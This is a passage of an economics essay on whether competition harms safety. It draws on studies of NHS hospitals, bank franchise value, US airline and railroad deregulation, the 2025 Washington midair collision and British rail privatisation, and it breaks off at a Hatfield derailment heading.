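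Later work weakened the heart-attack result. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) used data up to 2010–11 and allowed for different types of heart attack. It found no statistically significant effect on heart-attack or stroke deaths, but deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, against an average of 3.5%.

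*Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) then looked at the planned operations themselves, comparing hospitals that had an average number of rivals with hospitals that had none. The reform raised emergency readmissions by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from a base of 5.72%, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.9%. It had no effect on heart bypass operations, although *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler) concluded that it saved bypass patients' lives.

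Hip and knee results were probably worse because the fixed price was too low. Rough calculations by Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani suggest that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses. A hospital that loses money on each hip replacement has little reason to attract more hip patients.

When prices are fixed, competition improves quality only if the price exceeds the cost of treating an extra patient. A study of California hospitals by Gowrisankaran and Town is consistent with this. More competition for patients on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that pays fixed prices, raised death rates, while more competition for patients whose private insurers restrict their choice of hospital lowered them. This is nearly the reverse of the English pattern, but the researchers argued that Medicare was paying hospitals too little for heart-attack care.

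Few studies measure safety directly. In a 2019 paper published by Britain's competition authority, Whitehouse and Schiraldi studied harm to patients from falls, pressure ulcers, blood clots and urinary infections. They found that a merger in an area with few hospitals could significantly increase such harm unless it also brought clinical benefits. The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) disputes the paper's conclusion that competition benefits patients and calls for better-designed research.

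The finding for the 1990s is better supported than the one for the 2000s. It fits the theory and few people have disputed it, while the apparent benefits of fixed-price competition vary with the treatment and the years studied.

### Why safe companies need a price premium

Patients can't judge a surgeon in advance, and they rarely have the same hip replaced twice. But a typical English family practice sends about six patients a year for the operation, so its doctors can see how those patients fare and send later ones elsewhere if the results are poor. Hospitals therefore have a reputation to protect with those doctors.

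*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) and *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) model when reputation keeps a seller honest. Customers in these models can't see quality when they buy, but find out later. A seller can therefore cut quality and charge the same price until customers notice and leave. It stays honest only if it earns enough on each sale to make keeping those customers more profitable than cheating them.

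Suppose an honest company earns a margin of m on each unit after paying for safety. By skipping the safety measure it saves s a unit, and customers find out after T years. Cheating earns it an extra s for T years but loses it m in every later year. At an interest rate of r, honesty pays if

m ≥ s × ((1 + r)^T − 1)

The measure costs $0.20 a unit. Leaving accident losses aside, and with interest at 10%, the company needs the following margin to stay honest.

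| Time until customers find out | Margin needed per unit |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.02 |
| 5 years | $0.12 |
| 10 years | $0.32 |
| 20 years | $1.15 |

A margin of $2 is enough to keep a firm from cutting safety spending if customers would find out within 25 years. If competition reduces the margin to $0.10, they would have to find out within four. They are unlikely to notice that soon when the spending prevents rare accidents, since even a careless airline may go a decade without a crash.

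When honest sellers earn more than their costs, new companies have a reason to enter and undercut them. But sensible customers won't trust a new company with a very low price, because it has little to lose by cutting quality. In Shapiro's model, a new company has to sell good quality at a loss until it has a reputation, then recovers the loss from the premium it earns later. In Klein and Leffler's model, companies spend the premium on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as brand advertising. In both models, competition can remove excess profit over a company's lifetime and still leave the margin that gives it a reason to stay honest.

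This argument holds only if customers know roughly how much safety costs and can recognise a price too low to cover it. If they simply buy from the cheapest seller, the honest companies lose their customers first.

### Franchise value

After a serious accident, a company can lose future profits because customers leave or because a regulator revokes its licence. If it loses its licence, it loses its franchise value, the present value of all the profits it would have made. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $200 million a year that continues indefinitely is worth $2 billion.

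The safety measure cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. It therefore saves the company 1% of its franchise value each year, on top of the $10 million it saves in other accident losses.

| Yearly margin | Franchise value | Yearly saving, including $10 million of accident losses | Gain or loss after paying $20 million for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 billion | $30 million | +$10 million |
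| $100 million | $1 billion | $20 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $500 million | $15 million | −$5 million |

Economists developed this argument mainly for banks. A bank's owners keep the profit if risky loans succeed, while government deposit insurance covers much of the loss if they fail. Keeley, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), asked why, after half a century of deposit insurance, so many American banks failed in the 1980s. Keeley argued that regulation had once made bank charters valuable by limiting competition, and that as this protection weakened, banks had less to lose by taking risks.

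To test this, Keeley compared the market value of large banking companies with the book value of their assets. Companies with higher ratios, a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors thought them safer. But good managers may make a bank both valuable and cautious, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of market power from that of good management.

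*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), by Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, models how competition affects a bank's choice between prudent lending and gambling. A bank lends prudently if the extra profit it would make now by gambling is less than the future profits it would lose if the gamble failed, multiplied by the chance of failure. Competition for deposits raises the interest banks pay, which lowers those future profits. Requiring owners to put in more of their own capital gives them more to lose, but capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits. The best policy in the model therefore combines capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit interest rates, which protects banks' profit margins.

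Protecting companies' margins is an expensive way to improve safety. In the example, a company with a yearly margin of $50 million takes the safety measure only if its margin rises to $100 million, so its customers pay another $50 million a year. Ordering the company to take the measure costs $20 million. Higher margins make more sense when a regulator can't specify what the company should do to be safe or check whether it does it, which is often true of bank lending.

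Market power can also increase risk. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that banks with little competition charge borrowers more, and that borrowers who owe more take bigger gambles to repay. The threat of losing a licence also discourages risk only if companies believe it. A regulator can close one of ten similar companies, because the other nine can take its customers. It can't easily close the only supplier of an essential service, so the company with the largest franchise value may be the least likely to lose it.

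### Limited liability

Even a law that made companies liable for all the harm they caused would not always give them enough reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Such a company treats all accidents that would bankrupt it as equally costly, however many people they hurt.

The accident in the example does $5 billion of harm. If a company with $5 billion of assets had to pay for all of it, the measure would save the company $50 million a year, compared with a cost of $20 million. But a company with $500 million of assets could lose no more than that, so the measure would save it $5 million a year. A company needs at least $2 billion of assets for the savings to cover the cost.

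Competition makes this problem worse when it leaves companies with thin profits and little capital. A company may also put its most dangerous work in a small subsidiary so that victims can't claim the rest of its assets.

Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can see what companies do. An insurer that covers the full $5 billion could offer a discount of up to $50 million a year to a company that takes the measure. If the insurer can't check whether a company has taken it, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same premium, so companies gain nothing by taking care.

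### Competing on speed

Companies also compete to launch new services first. Testing a new service for longer may prevent accidents, but it delays the income from the service and may let a rival launch first. If rivals have to test for just as long, the company still has to wait for the income, but the extra testing doesn't put it behind them.

Suppose two companies are each about to launch a new version of their service, which would add $40 million a year to each company's profits. Another three months of testing would cut a new version's chance of causing a serious accident by two percentage points. This would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which the company would otherwise bear $20 million.

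The three-month delay costs a company $10 million in profit. If its rival launches on time, the company also loses 5% of its customers, who brought in $10 million a year. If they never come back, the present value of that loss is $100 million at an interest rate of 10%.

| | Only one company tests | Both companies test |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the delay | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value of customers lost to the rival | $100 million | $0 |
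| Accident losses avoided | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Change in the testing company's profit** | **−$90 million** | **+$10 million** |

Both companies would gain if they both tested, but a promise to do so would be hard to keep. If one delayed its launch to test, the other could launch at once and take its customers. A regulator removes that temptation by enforcing the same testing period on both.

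The cost of being late depends mostly on how easily customers switch. If a fifth of the lost customers returned each year, the loss would be worth $33 million instead of $100 million. The company still wouldn't test alone, but a much smaller penalty or reward would change its decision. A company that goes second can also benefit by learning from the first company's accidents.

A common testing period doesn't work if it leaves out an important rival, such as a foreign company that sells to the same customers. It also makes customers wait for a better service, and the wait may harm them more than the accidents it prevents would. Companies with popular older products may support a long period because it holds back newcomers.

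A regulator can require companies to pass a common test before launch instead of waiting for a set time. A company that finds a faster way to pass can launch earlier, so competition on speed gives it a reason to improve its testing methods. But competition also gives it a reason to prepare only for what the test covers, and the regulator has to know which dangers to include in the test.

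## Did flying become less safe when airlines began to compete on price?

The United States stopped regulating air fares but kept its airline safety rules, so the record of American airlines is a good test of how price competition affects safety. From 1938, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. By the 1970s a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), licensed pilots and aircraft, inspected airlines and ran air traffic control. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 began to remove the controls on fares and routes, and the CAB closed in 1985.

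### Competition under fixed fares

The CAB made it almost impossible to start an airline. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to run scheduled domestic services and granted none, according to the review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The CAB also kept weak airlines in business by giving them profitable routes or arranging mergers. It set fares to cover typical costs plus a 12% return, assuming airlines filled 55% of their seats.

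Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $5,500, including the airline's return on capital. With 55 passengers, the fare has to be $100. An airline that filled 70 seats could cover the same cost at $79, but the Civil Aeronautics Board generally didn't let efficient airlines charge less. Airlines competed on service instead, such as better meals and films. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, notes that this competition used up much of the profit that fixed fares were supposed to protect.

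Safety might have been part of that service. According to Oster (2012), *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, established airlines had long argued that they did more than the FAA required. If so, they could cut back without breaking any rules. Price competition also gave them a reason to. Carrying one more passenger costs an airline much less than its average cost per passenger, so airlines competing to fill empty seats can push fares too low to cover their total costs.

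*The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* (Bylow and Savage, 1991) estimates that deregulation lowered airfares by 8.6% after inflation.

### The accident record

American airlines had 6.5 accidents per million departures in the eleven years to 1978 and 3.5 in the next eleven. An accident here means an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, and most accidents kill nobody.

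Accidents had been declining for decades before deregulation in 1978, so comparing accident rates before and after can't show whether it helped or hurt safety. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, therefore estimated the trend in large airlines' accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. The rates after 1978 stayed close to that trend, with no statistically significant change in their level or in how fast they fell. They were slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but that period is too short to rule out chance.

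Safety might still have improved faster under the CAB. The causes of accidents are a further check, because cuts in maintenance or training should cause more accidents from equipment failure or pilot error but not from bad weather. Oster and Zorn (1989) classified each accident by the event that started it. Rose reports that the accident rate of established airlines fell by 54% between the 1970s and 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, and those that began with pilot error fell at least as much as the overall rate.

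In 1986–88 the rate of accidents from equipment failure was about 50% higher than in 1979–85, and the rate from pilot error was twice as high, though both were lower than before 1978. Airlines were growing quickly and hiring less experienced pilots. The share of major airlines' new pilots with under 2,000 hours of flying time rose from 1% in 1983 to 13% in 1986. But Morrison and Winston (1988) found that the pilots involved in accidents after deregulation had at least as much experience as those in accidents before it.

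After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down in flight. Kennet found this by studying the full histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines from 1964 to 1988. Airlines may have been doing unnecessary maintenance when fares set by the CAB covered the cost. Some maintenance can also cause failures, because mechanics sometimes make mistakes.

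Some cost-cutting compromised safety. The FAA fined Eastern Airlines $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged Eastern supervisors and employees with falsifying maintenance records. Eastern admitted in 1991 that some of the charges were true. Investigators attributed no accidents to the violations, so they would not show up in a study that counts accidents.

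### New airlines

The main evidence that deregulation made flying more dangerous comes from Barnett and Higgins (1989). They calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But in the second period the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. They concluded that the average risk was about 60% higher than it would have been without the new airlines.

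That estimate depends on three crashes. Sixteen of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. One of those three airlines, World, had flown charter jets for years before 1978 and was new only to scheduled service. The figures imply that the new airlines flew only about 5% of all flights, so moving one crash to the other group would change the estimate considerably.

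McKenzie, who opposed a return to fare control, objected that Barnett and Higgins assumed established airlines would have been as safe under continued CAB regulation as they were without it. Those airlines gained most of the extra traffic after 1978, and the experience may have made them safer. The CAB might have let in some new airlines anyway, since it was relaxing its rules before the law changed.

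New airlines look better when researchers count all accidents rather than only fatal ones. Evans (1989) found that their accident rate was less than half that of established airlines, other things being equal. The results may differ because experienced crews are better at keeping an accident from becoming fatal. Rose found that airlines with more experience had fewer fatal accidents, but not clearly fewer accidents overall.

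Later data gave more support to the concern about new airlines. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that in 1990–94, airlines up to five years old had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines. The difference appeared only after an airline's first year, perhaps because its fleet was then growing faster than the airline's ability to manage it.

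New airlines probably did add some risk. But that risk came from letting new companies into the market, which a government can do whether or not it lets airlines set their own fares, and the safety regulator can respond by inspecting new airlines more often.

### Commuter airlines and the rules of 1978

The CAB had made jet airlines keep flying unprofitable routes to small towns. When they left, they were usually replaced by commuter airlines, which flew small propeller planes and had a much worse safety record. In 1978, the year Congress deregulated the airlines, the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines on maintenance, crew training, pilot qualifications and equipment. It had been working on these rules since the early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to deregulation. Oster gives the number of passengers killed per million who boarded.

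| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| Whole industry | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

The 20 largest airlines already did what the new rules required, so they are a rough comparison group. Their death rate barely changed between the first two periods, while the rate fell by 63% for the next 30 airlines and by 69% for the rest. This is good evidence that the rules worked, even though airlines had just begun to compete more freely. The later improvement among larger commuter airlines was due more to better aircraft.

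Passengers in small towns lost less safety than feared, because the airlines that replaced jets were mostly large commuter airlines. On 60 routes where this happened, the new services also made fewer stops, and each take-off and landing adds risk. Oster and Zorn's figures imply 0.87 deaths per million trips on large commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets they replaced, while driving the same routes would have caused about 2 deaths per million trips.

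### Profit and accidents

Competition could also make flying more dangerous by leaving airlines short of money. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with data on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, because a crash can itself reduce profits. It also controlled for differences such as the length of flights and the share that were international.

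An operating margin 5 percentage points higher, such as 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal accidents the next year. The relationship was even stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which suggests that profit itself makes a difference and that good management doesn't fully explain the link.

The effect was concentrated among smaller airlines. For the smallest group, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with roughly 10% to 13% fewer accidents, while for the largest airlines it made no clear difference. There were too few accidents to be sure that the groups really differed, so Rose also looked at incidents, dangerous events that stop short of an accident. From 1981 to 1986, a margin 5 points higher went with about 20% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 10% to 12% fewer at medium-sized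 ones. The largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines decide which incidents to report, and careful ones may report more.

Small airlines may find it harder to borrow in a bad year, or the FAA may watch them less closely. The data can't show which explanation is right. Oster and colleagues (1992) found little relationship between changes in airlines' profits and their spending on maintenance, the most obvious expense to cut.

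These results would support price control only if it kept margins higher. Under the CAB, airlines spent much of their potential profit on service. Alfred Kahn, the CAB chairman who had championed deregulation, later called the industry's profit record since 1978 dismal and accepted that deregulation was substantially responsible. But fuel prices also jumped in those years, and there was a recession. According to Rose, the case for or against deregulation also depends on whether airlines were spending too little or too much on safety before 1978.

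Even if price control raised margins, passengers would pay a lot for each accident prevented. Suppose an airline has costs of $950 million, revenue of $1 billion and 200,000 flights a year. At 3.42 accidents per million flights, the average in Rose's sample for 1981–86, it has an accident about every 18 months. To raise its margin from 5% to 10%, it must charge passengers another $56 million a year. If accidents then fall by 5%, it avoids one accident every 29 years, at a cost to passengers of about $1.6 billion, and that accident would probably not have been fatal. Sending more inspectors to small airlines with poor profits, where the link between profits and accidents is strongest, would be much cheaper.

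Higher fares also lead some people to drive, which is far more dangerous. Bylow and Savage cite 12.8 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and 0.264 on airlines. They estimate that cheaper and more frequent flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988, two to three times the number who died in commercial aviation. Other estimates range from 27 to 1,700 a year, though Rose considers the highest implausible because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people switching from driving.

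### What a crash costs an airline

To test whether reputation gives airlines a reason to be careful, economists have measured how an airline's share price changes after a fatal crash, since the price reflects the profits investors expect.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied 62 fatal accidents on passenger flights between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated crashes caused by pilot error from those where the airline was not at fault. After the 34 pilot-error crashes, shares fell by 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss. Shares fell about half as much when the airline was not at fault, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that investors distinguished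 between the two kinds of crash.

These penalties are small. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year each. If each accident costs $31 million in market value, an airline that halves its risk gains only about $2.6 million a year. Insurance covers most of the cost of the aircraft and victims' claims, so an airline's own losses come mainly from higher premiums and lost customers.

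Few customers seem to avoid an airline for long after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes had almost no effect on demand before 1978. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Fare deregulation may have made passengers more willing to switch airlines, but the estimate for the later period is barely statistically significant. That estimate also implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the fall in the airlines' stock market value, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

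Investors and passengers responded differently when a crash cast suspicion on the aircraft itself. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 built by McDonnell Douglas crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded every DC-10. The grounding also lowered American's shares by 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s by 2.9%. But on 18 routes, passengers were no less likely to choose a DC-10 in the six months after the crash than in the six months before.

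After a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers avoided DC-10s for the first two weeks. Bookings recovered to within 10% of their earlier level in eight weeks, and McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the rest of the market. The large losses in 1979 may therefore have come more from the FAA's decision than from damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

Rose points out that reputation may still matter even if the reaction to crashes is weak. Even a careful airline has an occasional accident, so passengers may learn little from one crash. Airlines might still fear losing customers if they became much more dangerous than their rivals. But the reaction would also be weak if passengers knew almost nothing about safety, and the studies don't show which explanation is right.

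### The FAA's workload after 1978

If airlines had once exceeded the FAA's minimum standards and were now cutting back towards them, inspections mattered more. There was also more to inspect, because 119 new airlines started between 1978 and 1986. Yet budget cuts reduced inspector positions in FAA field offices by 18% between 1981 and 1984. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4.5 in 1976 to 1.5 in 1985.

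In the mid-1980s, FAA inspectors spent more than three-quarters of their time certifying new airlines, which left little time to check existing ones. The FAA let airlines' own pilots give other pilots their required flight tests, and some approved one another without flying. Investigators named poor FAA checks on pilot certification as a factor in a 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington. The FAA did not have enough inspectors for the new airlines until 1984, when many of those airlines were starting to fail or merge.

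Air traffic control was short of staff too. In 1981, the government fired nearly 10,000 striking controllers, just before traffic grew. McKenzie also blamed federal purchasing rules, under which a new airport radar took four to seven years to buy. A plan to modernise the system grew from ten years and $12 billion to sixteen years and $27 billion. McKenzie proposed deregulating air traffic control as well.

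Staffing recovered, but the FAA didn't always send inspectors where the risk was highest. ValuJet, a low-cost airline founded after deregulation, had an incident rate 40% above average through 1994. The FAA inspected it only about a third as often as other large new airlines. One of its aircraft later crashed, and investigators cited inadequate FAA oversight as a contributing cause.

Critics warned at a 1987 conference that airlines were using up a margin of safety built under the CAB, and that accidents would come later. Oster found that the predicted accidents did not occur. In 1988 a presidential commission found no support for the critics' argument, and by 2012 rates of every type of accident had fallen in all parts of commercial aviation. Better training and better equipment, such as devices that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, seem to have contributed most to the decline.

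### The collision near Washington in 2025

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, described it as the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001 in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

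The investigators found nothing wrong with the airline's maintenance or its pilots' qualifications, health or rest. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes failures in the parts of the system that the government runs. The FAA had placed a helicopter route under the approach to a runway, where a helicopter at the route's maximum height over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aircraft near the airport came within 1,000 feet of helicopters on two local routes 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA had these data and was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but couldn't produce records of the reviews.

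The agency had other warnings. After a similar near miss in 2013, it did not move the route or do more to warn pilots, and in 2023 it rejected a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The system relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners themselves. Investigators included this reliance in the official cause, and Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes them linking it to the aim of keeping traffic moving.

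The tower was below its target staffing on the night of the crash, but it had enough controllers for one to handle helicopters and another to handle airliners, so a shortage of controllers doesn't explain the crash. The supervisor left both jobs with one controller, who had twelve aircraft on the frequency 90 seconds before the collision.

Better equipment might have prevented the collision. A receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast could have given the jet's pilots their first warning 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20. The FAA had told the NTSB in November 2024 that it would not extend its requirements for this technology. These receivers are less useful to an airline if other aircraft don't broadcast their positions, so a common rule matters here.

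The crash is weak evidence about the effects of price competition, because the main failures were at the FAA and the Army, which don't compete for passengers. It does show that an organisation can neglect safety without pressure from rivals. The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so no outside inspector could order it to move the route, and the NTSB can only make recommendations.

The response has been uneven. The FAA closed the dangerous section of the route within weeks, and said in May 2026 that it had stopped relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and airliners apart near busy airports. The NTSB had addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, and by September 2026 it had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on requiring the receivers (Ryan, in *NTSB*, 2026). The Senate and the House had each passed a safety bill by the summer,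 but Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version (WTOP News, *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations*, 2026).

The number of flights at Reagan National is still in dispute. After the crash the FAA cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. Congress commissioned a review from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The review found in November 2026 that some of the weaknesses remained. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), it advised Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before authorising any more flights.

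## What happened to safety when railways and trucking were opened to competition?

American freight railroads and the British railway both moved towards competition late in the twentieth century, but in opposite ways. Each American railroad kept its own track and competed for freight with trucks, barges and other railroads. Britain put the track in a single company, had a regulator control what it charged, and let separate companies run the trains. Congress opened American trucking to competition in the same year as the railroads. Trucks use public roads, so trucking had no network to divide.

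### The Staggers Act

Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, traces the railroads' safety problems to the years before deregulation. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal agency, had to approve changes in freight rates and could make railroads keep running lines that lost money. A railroad couldn't offer one customer a lower price to keep that customer from switching to trucks. Several railroads went bankrupt, including the Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry. Railroads short of money put off track repairs just as they were introducing heavier freight cars, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. In a series of accidents in 1969, tank cars ruptured, with disastrous results for people living beside the track.

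Congress tightened safety regulation of railroads before it loosened economic regulation. A 1970 law gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) power over all areas of railroad safety, and the FRA set standards for six classes of track, each with its own speed limit. Ten years later, the Staggers Act let railroads set most of their rates, sign private contracts with customers and shed loss-making lines more easily. The Interstate Commerce Commission could still review the rates charged to captive shippers, such as coal producers with no practical alternative to rail, and the Surface Transportation Board took over that job in 1996. No law requires a railroad to open its track to rivals.

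### Track, jobs and accidents

The railroads' average return on investment rose from about 2% in the 1970s to around 7% in the two decades after the Act. They spent much more on track and employed far fewer people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending on track (1975 = 100) | 100 (1975) | About 450 (1985) |
| Employees of the largest freight railroads | 483,000 (1976) | 182,000 (1996) |
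| Small railroads | 212 (1980) | 550 (1994) |
| Reported train accidents | 8,451 (1980) | 2,647 (1987) |

Accidents fell partly because railroads had less need to sort cars into trains. Around 70% of collisions and 60% of derailments happen in yards and sidings, mostly during this sorting. Once railroads could negotiate with large customers, they ran more trains that carry one commodity from start to finish and need no sorting. Yard work fell from 30% of train miles in the mid-1970s to about 11% by the early 2000s. But this can't explain the whole improvement, because the number of collisions and derailments fell by more than a third between 1978 and 1981, when the amount of yard work had barely changed, according to the review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

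Railway workers' injury rates fell despite the job cuts. Savage's *Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* compares railroad workers with people in similar manufacturing jobs from 1973 to 2001. Railroad work had been getting more dangerous before deregulation and became much safer after it. Experience may have helped, since few workers left by choice. In a 1997 survey, employees of the four largest railroads had worked in the industry for an average of 21 years.

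Cuts caused trouble at some companies. Union Pacific bought the Southern Pacific railroad in the mid-1990s and had three fatal accidents in the next seven months, killing seven employees. Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) investigators found too few train crews and dispatchers, tired staff, and supervisors doing the paperwork of laid-off clerks. The FRA's head said there had been no warning in the company's safety figures. Regulators then proposed that merging railroads file a plan for combining their operations safely.

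In 1994–96, the new small railroads, most of which took over lines that larger companies had dropped, had about four times as many derailments per train mile as the largest railroads. That comparison is unfair to the small railroads because they do more yard work and inherited neglected track. A large railroad that receives an unsafe car from a small one can also take the car out of service and bill its owner for the repair, a check that new airlines did not face.

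### Did the railroads report their accidents?

The FRA relies on railroads to report their own accidents, so underreporting might explain some of the improvement. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the records of five railroads for *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989). It checked 532 accidents that the railroads had not reported and found that they should have reported 52. Four of the railroads had reported 968 accidents for 1987, so the missing cases would add about 5%. Even if the true gap were several times larger, it could not account for a fall of more than two-thirds.

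The railroads' accident counts from this period are much more accurate than their figures for cost or severity. For 156 injuries, the railroads reported 2,176 lost workdays, while their own records showed 8,023. They also understated the damage from accidents. GAO attributed most errors to poor procedures, such as never updating the first estimate made at the scene.

### How much of the improvement came from the safety regulator?

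Railroads credit their better finances for the fall in accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration argued at a 1995 congressional hearing that deregulation had merely given railroads the money to respond to the agency's promptings.

The timing gives each side some support. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage, 1998) reports that the rate of accidents caused by bad track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, then fell to a quarter of its peak by the mid-1990s. The FRA's track standards date from the early 1970s, so they did not prevent the rise. But the FRA began inspecting much more track in 1978, just as the rate started to fall. The largest increase in track spending came only after 1982. From then on, inspections and spending moved so closely together that statistical analysis can't separate their effects.

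The rate of accidents caused by defective equipment did not track the rate of inspections. Inspections of cars and locomotives per train mile almost doubled between 1981 and 1983, then gradually fell back, while the accident rate declined steadily throughout, to a third of its 1981 level. Savage suggests that inspectors spent much of their time on minor faults, such as bent handholds, that have little to do with collisions or derailments.

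The FRA's penalties were weak too. By the end of 1989, the agency took about 36 months to review a case and had a backlog of 18,000 violations, according to GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1991). The same defects recurred at the same railroads. The fines were too small and came too late to give senior managers much reason to change how they maintained track.

The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* summarises a study in which Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act. They measured safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules, and found that these restrictions had quadrupled since 1975 but had little effect on safety after 1980. But a count of rules doesn't measure how often inspectors enforce them. Track inspections increased in the same years as railroads'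 profits, so part of the effect they attribute to the Act may be due to the inspections.

The money was probably essential, since railroads that can't afford to replace their track won't do so just because an inspector reports defects. Consistent with this, an earlier study by Golbe found that among railroads that lost money in the mid-1960s, those with larger losses had more accidents, while among profitable railroads profit made no clear difference. Once railroads had the money, inspectors may have influenced how quickly they repaired their track and where they started.

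Owning the track also gave American railroads a reason to spend the money on it. When a rail breaks, the railroad usually loses its own locomotives and has to compensate its own customers.

### How Britain paid for its track

From April 1994, the British government divided the national operator, British Rail, into about 100 organisations and sold them. Railtrack owned the track and signals, train companies competed for contracts to run passenger services, and engineering contractors maintained the line. Electricity has a similar split between the company that owns the wires and the companies that use them.

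Railtrack earned most of its income from the access charges train companies paid to use its track. The regulator capped the total for several years at a time, based on what Railtrack should need to run, maintain and renew the network. Train companies paid most of it as a fixed sum, however many trains they ran, and the rest as a small charge per mile to cover wear and electricity. As under other price caps, Railtrack kept any savings until the next review, even if they came from putting off track renewal.

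Under a separate system of delay payments, staff traced each significant delay to the company that caused it. If Railtrack caused more delay than an agreed benchmark, it paid the train companies for each extra minute, and if it caused less, they paid Railtrack. A train company also had to pay if its train broke down and held up others.

These payments rewarded Railtrack for running trains on time at low cost, but not for keeping the track in good condition, because a crack that delayed no trains cost the company nothing. Extra trains wore out the rails faster but brought in little extra money.

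Delay payments could even discourage caution. Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a rail that can't be replaced for a month. Slowing 100 trains a day by two minutes each, at £30 a minute, would cost Railtrack £6,000 a day, or £180,000 for the month. Running them at full speed would cost nothing unless the rail broke. If a derailment would cost Railtrack £100 million, slowing the trains would save it money on average only if the chance of a derailment that month was above about 1 in 560. But if the total harm to society would be £500 million, slowing them would be worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 2,800.

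Railtrack reduced its spending at first. *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* (Smith, 2004) describes significant savings in operating costs in the early years after privatisation, before a derailment forced the industry to reconsider how much maintenance and renewal the network needed.

### The Hatfield derailment

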